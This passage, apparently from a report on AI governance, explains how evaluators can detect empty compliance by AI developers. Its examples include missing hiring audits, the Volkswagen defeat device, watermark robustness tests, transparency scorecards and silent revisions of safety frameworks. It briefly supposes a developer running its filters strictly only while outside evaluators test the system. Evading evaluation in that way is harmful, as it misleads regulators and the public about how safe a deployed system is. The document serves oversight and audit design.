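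Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that the structures became symbols of compliance inside organisations before they did in court. In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) analysed a representative sample of federal opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the existence of such structures without examining them. Some of that association may run the other way, because a judge who already thinks the employee's case is weak has less reason to examine the employer's procedures.

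*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identifies three conditions that favour the process: ambiguous law, no clear measure of the outcome, and intermediaries such as lawyers who tell companies what the law requires. SB 53 meets all three, and it goes further than the Civil Rights Act by openly leaving developers to write the standard. Judges would complete the process if they accepted a published framework as proof that a developer had been careful, but would interrupt it if they asked for the test logs.

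### What an honest audit can miss

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that researchers had concentrated only on policy–practice decoupling, in which staff do not do what the policy says. In means–ends decoupling, staff follow the policy but it does not achieve its purpose. They think this second kind is now more common and more serious, because organisations are under growing pressure to make their conduct match their policies.

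Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model with 200 questions about pathogens, and to add filters if the model answers more than 60 correctly. Staff run the test on time, record 48 correct answers and release the model without filters. An auditor reads the framework, checks the logs, reruns the test, gets the same score and correctly reports that the developer complied. But the questions cover textbook knowledge, and the real danger is that the model can help a novice troubleshoot laboratory work, which the test doesn't measure.

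The auditor could not have discovered this by comparing conduct with the framework, because the mistake is in the framework. Greater honesty or fuller access to the logs would not help. Somebody would have to check whether the test measures what it is supposed to, for instance by asking novices to attempt a harmless laboratory task with and without the model. Illinois will require a yearly audit of whether a developer complies. That audit should expose staff who skip tests, but it may well miss a test that measures the wrong thing.

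Bromley and Powell also expect organisations with this problem to grow more complex, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their core goals. A larger compliance department is therefore weak evidence of safer conduct.

### When a measurable stand-in stops tracking the purpose

Legislators can rarely regulate danger directly, so they choose something measurable to stand in for it. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI, collects cases in which such a proxy failed. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, to keep them from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Ordinary computers kept getting faster, so officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more changes,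 to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link cheap, unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept this type of limit until 2006.

That rule failed without anyone cheating, but companies may also design products to avoid a limit. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two chips to meet the rules and sold the new versions in China. The Commerce Department took a year to announce a ban on those versions.

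The threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53 has both weaknesses. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability. A model that takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.8 × 10^26 next year, and a new developer could train an equally dangerous one without the law applying. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* therefore recommends updating thresholds and using them as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) advises lawmakers to use technical proxies sparingly. Few people would abolish such proxies, though. "Drive safely" expresses the purpose of a speed limit better than a number does, but drivers and police would find it much harder to apply.

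A published framework is a proxy for careful conduct. It may have been a fair proxy when frameworks were voluntary and the less careful companies did not publish one. Once the law requires every large developer to publish a framework, having one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

### New York's missing audits

Outsiders can misread a missing document as easily as a published one. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also post the results and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents in October and November 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and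 the researchers checked what they found. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues declined to conclude that the other 95% of employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use identical software and only one of them would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. The researchers listed seven possible explanations for an employer having no audit online, including that it used no such tool, had decided that its tool was outside the law, was still looking for an auditor, or had an audit that it preferred not to show. They called this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can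 count the employers that comply but not the ones that violate the law.

Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up enquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said that it used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for New York jobs to comply with the law. In the count of audits, this company looks the same as one that ignored the law, although by its own account the law had changed its conduct. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) also reported that some employers were avoiding the tools, even without enforcement.

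The audits that employers did post were oddly favourable. Each reports impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of 386 published ratios were below that level, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, would fall short. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The law set no minimum ratio, but a bad result could help someone suing for discrimination, which gave these clients a motive to withhold it. Wright and colleagues could not prove that employers were hiding bad audits, because employers with fairer tools may have been more willing to comply.

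Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits by November 2024, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. They noticed employers and auditors posting new audits at the same web address as the old ones, which erased the earlier record. They also showed that the ratios for many tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for applicants whose race or sex the employer had not recorded. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.9. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had left the question about sex blank, the true ratio is 0.75.

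A state audit in December 2025 suggests that some employers that disclosed nothing were violating the law. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, city officials had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same group. The State Comptroller's statement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), explains that the city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors called the city's enforcement ineffective.

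SB 53 mostly avoids this problem for frameworks, since few companies meet its thresholds and a missing framework would be obvious. The problem does arise with incident reports, because a developer that files none for a year may have had no serious incidents or may have judged that each one fell outside the definition.

### Checking the conduct or the product itself

Meyer and Rowan used the car as their example of a product that governments can inspect, but Volkswagen later showed how inspection can fail. From the 2009 model year, the company sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test and turned them down on the road. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University fitted two Volkswagens with portable instruments and drove them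 on ordinary roads. The cars emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, although both had passed in the laboratory. A BMW tested the same way generally met the standard.

Volkswagen's test results were accurate, but its cars' emissions were that low only during tests. Higher emissions on the road did not prove cheating, because diesel engines can legitimately emit more on a steep hill or in the cold. After the researchers' report appeared in May 2014, the company blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency then publicly accused it of installing it in about 482,000 cars. An AI developer could create a similar gap without special software by running its filters at full strength whenever an outside evaluator had access and relaxing them afterwards. An evaluator would need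 to test the service that customers use, at times the developer did not choose.

Watermarks allow a similar check on an AI product. A watermark is a hidden signal that marks text, sound or images as AI-generated. The EU AI Act requires machine-readable marking that is robust "as far as this is technically feasible", but sets no numerical threshold for robustness. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four watermarking systems from Google and Meta on five outputs each, before and after routine edits such as paraphrasing, compressing or changing the playback speed. For text and audio, they detected the mark in 9 of 10 originals but only 1 of 20 edited versions. For images and video, they detected it in all 10 originals and 19 of 20 edited versions.

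Both kinds of system would let a company state truthfully that it watermarks its output, but only the image and video marks would usually survive ordinary use. The sample is small, and the text result is less reliable than the totals suggest. The detection threshold for text was 0.52 and the best unedited sample scored 0.527, so the mark was barely detectable before anyone edited the text. The audio result is clearer, because scores fell from 1.00 to almost zero when the researchers changed the playback speed. Nemecek and colleagues add that outsiders often cannot run such checks on the products people use, because companies restrict access to the detectors.

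### How software staff see their duties

People in a company may follow some duties willingly and treat others as paperwork. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied this at a start-up that makes AI tools for industrial training. In November 2025, eight staff (three AI engineers, four software developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes discussing what they would do about each of 14 duties drawn from the EU AI Act and agreeing where to place it on a chart of impact against effort.

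Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system and designing for human oversight both scored near the high-impact, low-effort corner of the chart. Logging scored high on both impact and effort. Technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management were in the low-impact, high-effort corner, labelled the "money pit". The staff valued duties that helped users or themselves, and already wanted a logging system to trace errors that customers reported. They saw documentation and formal risk management as work for auditors, and rated the benefit of documentation beyond compliance as negligible. Data governance scored badly partly because they could not tell what it required of a company that doesn't train its own models.

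The frontier laws mainly demand written frameworks and documented risk assessments, which resemble the duties at the bottom of the chart. If staff at frontier developers feel the same way, they are most likely to perform these duties for show. But the study's measure of "impact" was the opinion of eight people at one firm, whose products were not in the Act's high-risk category. The researchers did not observe anyone doing the unpopular work badly. Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so his colleagues may have spoken more favourably about the rules than they felt.

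The start-up also shows why compliance without any change in conduct need not be a sham. Its staff checked the product's disclosures to users about AI, found that the existing design already met the duty, and only had to write this down. The document was accurate even though the rule had not changed the product.

### When a symbol hardens into practice

A company may later start to follow a policy it adopted for appearances. To make the policy look convincing, it has to hire people, give them titles and let them write procedures, and some of those people will take the job seriously. Meyer and Rowan observed that staff who publicly commit to the façade also commit to making things work in practice.

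Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a new budgeting procedure while its officials kept allocating money the old way. To keep up the appearance of using it, the agency recruited people who turned out to believe in the procedure. As these recruits gained influence, the agency began actually using the procedure to budget.

*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) examines the same American workplace programmes that Edelman regarded as largely symbolic, using data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. Evaluating managers on diversity and providing diversity training did the least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Workplaces that made particular staff or a committee responsible for diversity saw the broadest gains, and training and evaluations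 also worked better there.

The start-up also showed signs of compliance in form only, though the evidence is weaker. It already held a certificate for its AI management system, but certification had not made its developers aware of what the Act required of each product. After the workshop, one participant said that governance seemed less like a "necessary evil", and the company turned the group's ideas into ordinary development tasks. The researchers followed the tasks for only eight weeks.

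Time alone does not seem to be enough, since American employers kept many of their procedures for decades without much effect. The successful cases had people with the job of making the policy work and some power to do it. An evaluator who finds a thin framework in its first year should therefore ask who is responsible for it, whether that person can delay a release, and whether the company replaces them with someone equally senior when they leave. Good answers would make internalisation more likely but would not show that it had happened.

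### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

A real gap between policy and practice need not be deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012, *Faking it or muddling through?*) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational corporations and found that policy and practice diverged in different ways and for different reasons, even among firms under identical pressures. Where parts of a firm responded locally, without coordination, the gap could be intentional or unintentional.

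Each trace in the table is therefore a reason to look further, not a finding of bad faith. An evaluator can then look for a fact that fits only one of the explanations. For instance, if a promised test has no entry in the log, the evaluator can ask for the model's raw answers. A team that ran the test but misfiled the record should still have those answers.

| Form of empty compliance | Trace it leaves | Innocent explanation for the same trace |
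|---|---|---|
| Staff ignore the policy | The framework promises a test, but the log has no entry before release | The team ran the test and stored the results elsewhere |
| Staff follow the policy, but it does not work | Logs are complete, yet the harm continues | Use of the product has grown, and the harm would be worse without the policy |
| The company defines itself out of the rule | It posts no audit, notice or incident report | The rule does not apply, or the company gave up the regulated activity because of it |
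| The company publishes only good results | Nearly all published scores are favourable, or a bad report disappears | The company fixed or dropped its worst products |
| The company behaves well only under test | Results are better in announced tests than in ordinary use | Ordinary use is harder than the test for technical reasons |
| The company designs around a threshold | Several products sit just below the limit | Cost or customer demand favours that size |
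| The company adds a safeguard that does not last | A watermark is detectable at first but not after a routine edit | No available method survives that edit |
| The company promises too little to break | The framework says "appropriate" where it could give a number, and nobody ever records a breach | The science is unsettled, and a precise promise would soon be wrong |
| The company writes documents only for the auditor | Records all date from the week before the deadline | Staff were writing down what they already did |

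## Scoring public disclosures against a rule

Most people who judge AI developers have only what the companies publish and can't ask for test logs or a model's raw answers. To score a company's documents against a rule, they usually split the rule into small yes-or-no questions, called indicators, look for the answers in the documents, and count the yeses. The score shows how much of the rule the company has publicly claimed to follow. This is weaker evidence than a finding of formal compliance, because the company may do less or more than it claims.

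### From a duty to a score

For example, SB 53 requires a transparency report with each new model. A scorer might check whether the report describes at least one assessment of catastrophic risk, gives the result, and explains what outside evaluators did.

The question about evaluators is ambiguous. One developer might write that it "consulted external experts", while another names the evaluator and says which version of the model it tested and for how long. The scorer has to decide and write down in advance which of these counts as a yes. Otherwise, the scorer will tend to give a company with a good reputation the benefit of the doubt.

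Scorers also have to decide what counts as evidence. If they accept only each company's own documents, they treat all companies alike, but they leave out anything a journalist or whistleblower has revealed. They also need a cut-off date, because otherwise the last company they look at has had the longest time to publish.

Two people then independently score every company on every indicator, noting the passage that supports each yes. They compare results and settle their disagreements. Ideally they also send the draft to the companies, which often know of a document the scorers missed. They add up the points last, which requires deciding how much each indicator is worth.

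### Sixteen companies and eight pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this method on the pledges that 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. The eight pledges cover red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), sharing information about risks, securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and using AI to address society's greatest challenges.

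The researchers took 30 indicators from the wording of the pledges, between two and seven for each pledge. For example, they split the pledge on societal risks into four questions about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. Even these questions needed interpretation. To earn the point for empowering a trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did so.

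Wang and her co-authors counted only what each company had published itself by December 31, 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each, and the whole team discussed the disagreements. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple came last with four (13%). The average score was 53%.

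Companies scored worst on securing model weights. The three indicators were whether a company kept its weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect threats from insiders, and limited access to staff who needed it. The average score is 17% in the abstract, which also says that 11 companies scored zero, but 23% in the results section. The difference is due to Palantir, which has all three points in the detailed table but is listed among the zeros in the text. On either figure, most companies had published nothing that satisfied any of the indicators. Some of them may still guard their weights closely, and the pledge hardly suited others, which largely do not develop models.

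The highest average score, 92% for marking AI-generated content, is also misleading because companies with no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that made such models averaged about 84%. A scorer can avoid this problem by marking the indicator "not applicable" for the other companies and leaving it out of their totals.

Some points were deserved but easy to earn. All 16 companies met the indicator for joining a forum on AI safety because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Points for rewarding outsiders who report flaws were much rarer, and eight companies earned none, but a company could earn one with a limited programme. In 2024, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that the reward programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the pledge but excluded important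 problems, such as prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave all three companies the point for including AI systems in their programmes. A yes-or-no indicator cannot distinguish a narrow programme from a broad one unless its criterion sets a minimum scope.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. The researchers doubt that two extra months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish. They suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the pledges better, which would make the gap a selection effect, not evidence that signing changed anything.

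The gap between the July signatories and the later group may have more to do with what kind of company signed than with when it signed. Six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. Inflection's score supports this explanation, but one company is not enough to confirm it.

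### How weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose a scorer gives two invented companies a 1 or a 0 on each of four indicators. Each company's score is the weighted average of its points. The scorer first weights every indicator equally. A colleague objects that anyone who steals a model's weights can strip out its other safeguards, so protecting the model's weights should count three times as much as each other indicator.

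| Indicator | Company A | Company B | Weight, first scorer | Weight, colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a safety framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reports the results of its risk tests | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names its outside evaluators | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Describes how it protects its weights | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Score for Company A** | | | 3/4 = 75% | 3/6 = 50% |
| **Score for Company B** | | | 2/4 = 50% | 4/6 = 67% |

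The ranking has flipped, although neither company has done anything different. Both companies have a framework, so that item doesn't affect the ranking. Company A has two points that B lacks, and B has one that A lacks, for protecting the weights. B ranks higher if that point counts for more than A's two combined, and the companies tie if it counts exactly double.

Weighting also changes the ranking in the White House scores. Google scores higher than Microsoft (77% to 73%) if every indicator counts equally, but Microsoft scores higher (74% to 72%) if every pledge does. This is mainly because Microsoft did better on the pledges about model-weight security and outside reports, which have only three and two indicators. Wang and colleagues publish both sets of figures and the score on every indicator, so readers can apply their own weights.

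Scorers can check whether a ranking is robust by looking at the points on which two companies differ. If one company has every point the other has and some more, it ranks higher under any positive weights.

### How far two coders agree

Two coders will agree on many scores by luck. If both say yes nine times in ten, they will usually match even if neither has read the documents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement observed, subtracts the agreement to expect by chance, and divides the result by the most that the coders could have gained over chance:

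kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each score 100 items. Both say yes to 45 and both say no to 40. The first coder alone says yes to another ten, and the second alone says yes to the remaining five. They agree on 85 items, a rate of 0.85. The first coder said yes 55 times and the second 50 times, so the probability that both say yes by chance is 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275, and the probability that both say no by chance is 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Chance agreement is the sum of these, 0.50, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

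Suppose instead that nearly every company meets nearly every indicator. Both coders say yes to 80 items and no to five, and they disagree on 15 as before. The first coder says yes 90 times in total and the second 85. Chance agreement rises to 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.78, and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or about 0.32. The coders still agree on 85% of the items, but they agree on only five of the 20 items that at least one of them marked no, and readers of a scorecard usually care most about the noes.

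Wang and colleagues report that their two coders initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 76%, which they call substantial. If each coder answered yes at about the rate found in the final scores, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.51, which is only "moderate" on a widely used scale. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the wording of the pledges. This is useful to know because a company's own lawyers and engineers could presumably disagree about the same phrases.

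A high kappa shows that two people can apply the rubric the same way. They may still share a misreading of the rule, or the rubric may measure the wrong things.

### Two indexes that rank developers differently

The White House scores describe companies before either SB 53 or the EU's duties for general-purpose models applied. Later scorecards cover related topics but do not repeat the 30 questions. For instance, the Partnership on AI reviewed how 13 providers document the effects of their models after release, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Two broader indexes let readers compare the same companies.

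*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Two of the researchers also worked on the White House study.

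In the same edition, eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they prevented theft of model weights, and the researchers say some did so because the information was requested for the index. That is a better result than in the White House study, but the two are only loosely comparable because the set of companies is different and one indicator has replaced three.

The average across all topics fell from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Much of this decline may come from changes to the index rather than changes in what companies disclose. The team kept only nine of the old indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones, many of them stricter. Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report for the index, so the researchers searched for its disclosures themselves. Some of the decline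 is real, though. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not do so in 2025.

By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses expert grades to rate nine companies. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, under 37 headings. It accepted news reports, lawsuits, safety benchmark results and answers to its own survey, as well as company documents. Seven experts then gave letter grades in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each heading. The institute averaged the grades, with an A worth 4.0 and an F worth 0.

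The two indexes have eight companies in common.

| Company | Transparency Index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.66) |
| Google | 41 | C (2.01) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C (2.28) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | F (0.47) |
| Meta | 31 | D+ (1.32) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D- (0.87) |
| Mistral | 18 | F (0.33) |
| xAI | 14 | F (0.65) |

Both publications contain small inconsistencies. One passage in the Transparency Index gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the published average matches only 46 and 31. The AI Safety Index gives OpenAI a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported a C, which fits the grade boundaries.

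Anthropic leads this group on each index, and Mistral and xAI are near the bottom. The indexes differ most on DeepSeek, which narrowly beats Meta on transparency but fails on safety. DeepSeek published a lot about how it built its model, earning 75% of the points for basic information about the model and 44% of those for computing power. It earned none for monitoring after release or for safeguards in products built on the model. The safety experts mostly assessed precautions like these, and DeepSeek had no published safety framework for them to grade.

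OpenAI and Google swap places for a similar reason. Google disclosed more about its training data and about access to its model, but OpenAI scored higher on the Transparency Index's indicators for risks (60% to Google's 20%) and for safeguards built into the model (80% to 40%). Those indicators alone would put OpenAI ahead, as the safety experts did. Timing may also matter, because the Transparency Index scored the flagship models the companies had chosen by May 2025, and the AI Safety Index looked at their successors a year later.

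Someone who disputes a score in the Transparency Index can find and challenge the exact indicator behind it. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, for example, is hard to overturn. The two companies differ on 15 indicators, of which Anthropic meets 13 and OpenAI meets two, so OpenAI could come out ahead only if its policies on data deletion and rewards for finding flaws counted for more than Anthropic's 13 indicators combined. Outsiders can't check an AI Safety Index grade this way, because the institute publishes the evidence it gave the experts but keeps their individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights. They can't even tell whether the experts behind a C agreed or disagreed.

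Expert judgement is better than yes-or-no questions at detecting empty compliance. The experts marked xAI down because its framework did not connect crossing a risk threshold to a decision about release. xAI would have received the point if the question had been only whether its framework contained thresholds.

The AI Safety Index is also less suited to measuring compliance with a rule because it includes criteria that the rule does not. One of its headings records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. No law or pledge discussed here requires that endorsement, but an assessment of SB 53 based on the overall grade would include it.

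### Who mentions the AI Act, and what they write

Both indexes cover a few well-known companies. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, November 2026) instead looks for references to the EU AI Act across all of Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small applications. Owners can describe each of these on a page called a "card". The researchers collected more than four million cards in September 2026, about a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

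They found 1,394 cards that mentioned the Act, or about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,012 described models. Two coders sorted the cards by how the Act was mentioned, and placed 955 of the model cards (94%) in the category of statements of compliance or responsibility. These statements were typically a sentence or a short paragraph. Some owners affirmed that their model complied, some told users in the EU that they were responsible for following the law, and others gave their own view of which risk category applied. The researchers concluded that the statements focus on who is responsible and include little about how anyone achieves compliance.

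Counting mentions as evidence of compliance would therefore be a serious mistake. The mentions were also hard to count. The searches returned 3,332 cards, discussions and records of changes, and the coders threw out more than half. Most of the false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the language code for Arosi.

The study shows why it helps to report kappa alongside simple agreement. The coders agreed on 98% of the records of changes and 95% of the cards, but kappa was slightly lower for the records of changes (0.89 against 0.91). About nine in ten of those records were irrelevant, so two coders who marked nearly all of them irrelevant would have agreed most of the time anyway.

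The other cards don't mention the Act, but as with New York's missing hiring audits, this does not mean that their owners are breaking it. A card can contain the documentation the Act requires without naming the law. Datasets and small applications often have different duties or none, and free open-source models without systemic risk face lighter requirements. Nine owners argued on their cards that all or part of the Act did not apply to them. One relied on a threshold of 10^23 operations, which appears in the Commission's non-binding guidelines but not in the Act.

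A few mentions of the Act do concern developers' conduct. In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two image generators, said they had withdrawn the models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. Withdrawing a model is a bigger step than writing a sentence about responsibility, so this is better evidence of a response to the law, though the owners also said they were tidying up older models. Discussions elsewhere on the site contained 15 complaints about alleged violations, but one user had opened ten of them, and other users had reported that person for spam in three cases.

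### Missing evidence, good writers and learned rubrics

Critics of scorecards point out that a company can act without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues accept this. A zero means only that the scorers found no public evidence of action. Apart from the pledge on public reporting, the companies never promised the White House that they would publish proof, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights.

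The researchers may also have missed relevant information. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent repeat the search for information on the six companies that did not submit reports. On average, for each company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. Some of what it returned only looked relevant, so people still had to check its work.

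The objection is much weaker when disclosure is itself the duty. If a transparency report under SB 53 omits the results of a risk assessment and the developer has not invoked its right to redact, the developer has not complied, whatever tests it ran in private. An evaluator should therefore score duties to publish separately from duties to act, because a confirmed omission breaches a duty to publish but, for a duty to act, is a reason to ask the company what it did.

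The need for secrecy is also a weaker excuse for withholding information when competitors disclose it. At least one company in the White House study met each of the three indicators on weight security, which suggests that a company can disclose some of its precautions without helping anyone steal the weights.

Another complaint is that scorecards reward good writers. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the 2025 Transparency Index averaged 54 points, and the six whose reports the researchers had to compile averaged 25. The gap may exist because open companies are more willing to take part, but effort clearly helped. After seeing their draft scores, companies gained almost ten points on average by correcting or adding to their disclosures, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A company with a large policy team can do this more easily than one without, even if their engineers take the same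 care.

Scorers can reduce this advantage by asking for material that is hard to produce without doing the work. Wan and colleagues count a risk evaluation as reproducible only if the company publishes the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat it. Four companies reported risk evaluations when they released their models, but only IBM met this standard. Without such material, scorers have to trust what companies report. The Future of Life Institute says it must assume official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation.

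Companies also adapt their disclosures to the rubric. In 2024 they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in response to the Transparency Index. Scorers want this response if the indicators cover useful information, but a company can satisfy the wording of an indicator without disclosing much. Under the old rubric, a developer could earn a point for describing its model's abilities in terms as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition scores developers on whether they say which abilities they specifically trained the model to have.

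Stricter questions make the score more informative but break the comparison with earlier years, as the fall from 58 to 41 shows. The Future of Life Institute instead carried over 35 of its 37 headings from the previous edition, which makes changes easier to follow but gives companies longer to learn what earns a good grade. Scorers can get some of both benefits by keeping a fixed core of indicators, reporting it separately, and replacing the rest as companies learn them. They could also keep new questions secret until the cut-off date. That would be fair only if every question followed from the published rule, since companies can't comply with duties they haven't been told about.

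## Tracking how developers rewrite their own safety frameworks

A score for a safety framework goes out of date when the company rewrites the framework. SB 53 lets developers drop their own promises, so an evaluator who checks a developer's conduct only against the current text may find that the developer kept its promises both before and after dropping one. The evaluator has to compare versions of the framework to notice the change.

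### How to compare two versions

The evaluator first needs to save a dated copy of every version to be able to prove what changed, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, found nine files replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, but by late March 2025 Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, which left out models that equalled the best existing ones without exceeding them.

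The evaluator next lists every commitment in the old version and finds its counterpart in the new one. Software can highlight each altered word, but someone has to judge which alterations matter. Replacing "will" with "may" weakens a commitment, but a company can reword a whole page without changing what it promises. The evaluator codes each change as strengthening, weakening or neutral under rules fixed beforehand, and lists new commitments separately.

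Finally, the evaluator reads the company's account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and judges whether someone who read only that account would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. The EU Code of Practice requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, while SB 53 requires only a justification.

### How much change developers leave out of their accounts

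Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, applied this method to every public version of 12 developers' frameworks. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, which together contained 710 commitments, including those new to the later version.

Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu coded it as weaker. Zhu labeled each material change "announced", "partially announced" if the company mentioned the area but not the direction or substance of the change, or "silent" if the company's account did not identify the change.

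Zhu calculated the share of silent changes with partially announced changes counted as silent (the strict rate) and without them (the lenient rate). OpenAI's 2025 rewrite contained 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent, so its strict rate was 57% (24/42) and its lenient rate was 24% (10/42). Across the 392 material changes in the eight pairs for which the company published an account, the strict rate was 64% and the lenient rate was 30%.

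| Developer and versions | Weaker, removed or moved elsewhere | Stronger | New | Strict silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
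| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account published |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account published |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account published |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account published |

About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Also counting each of the 173 new commitments as a strengthening lowers the share to 48%. Neither figure measures whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because losing one promise to pause training may matter more than gaining ten promises to publish reports.

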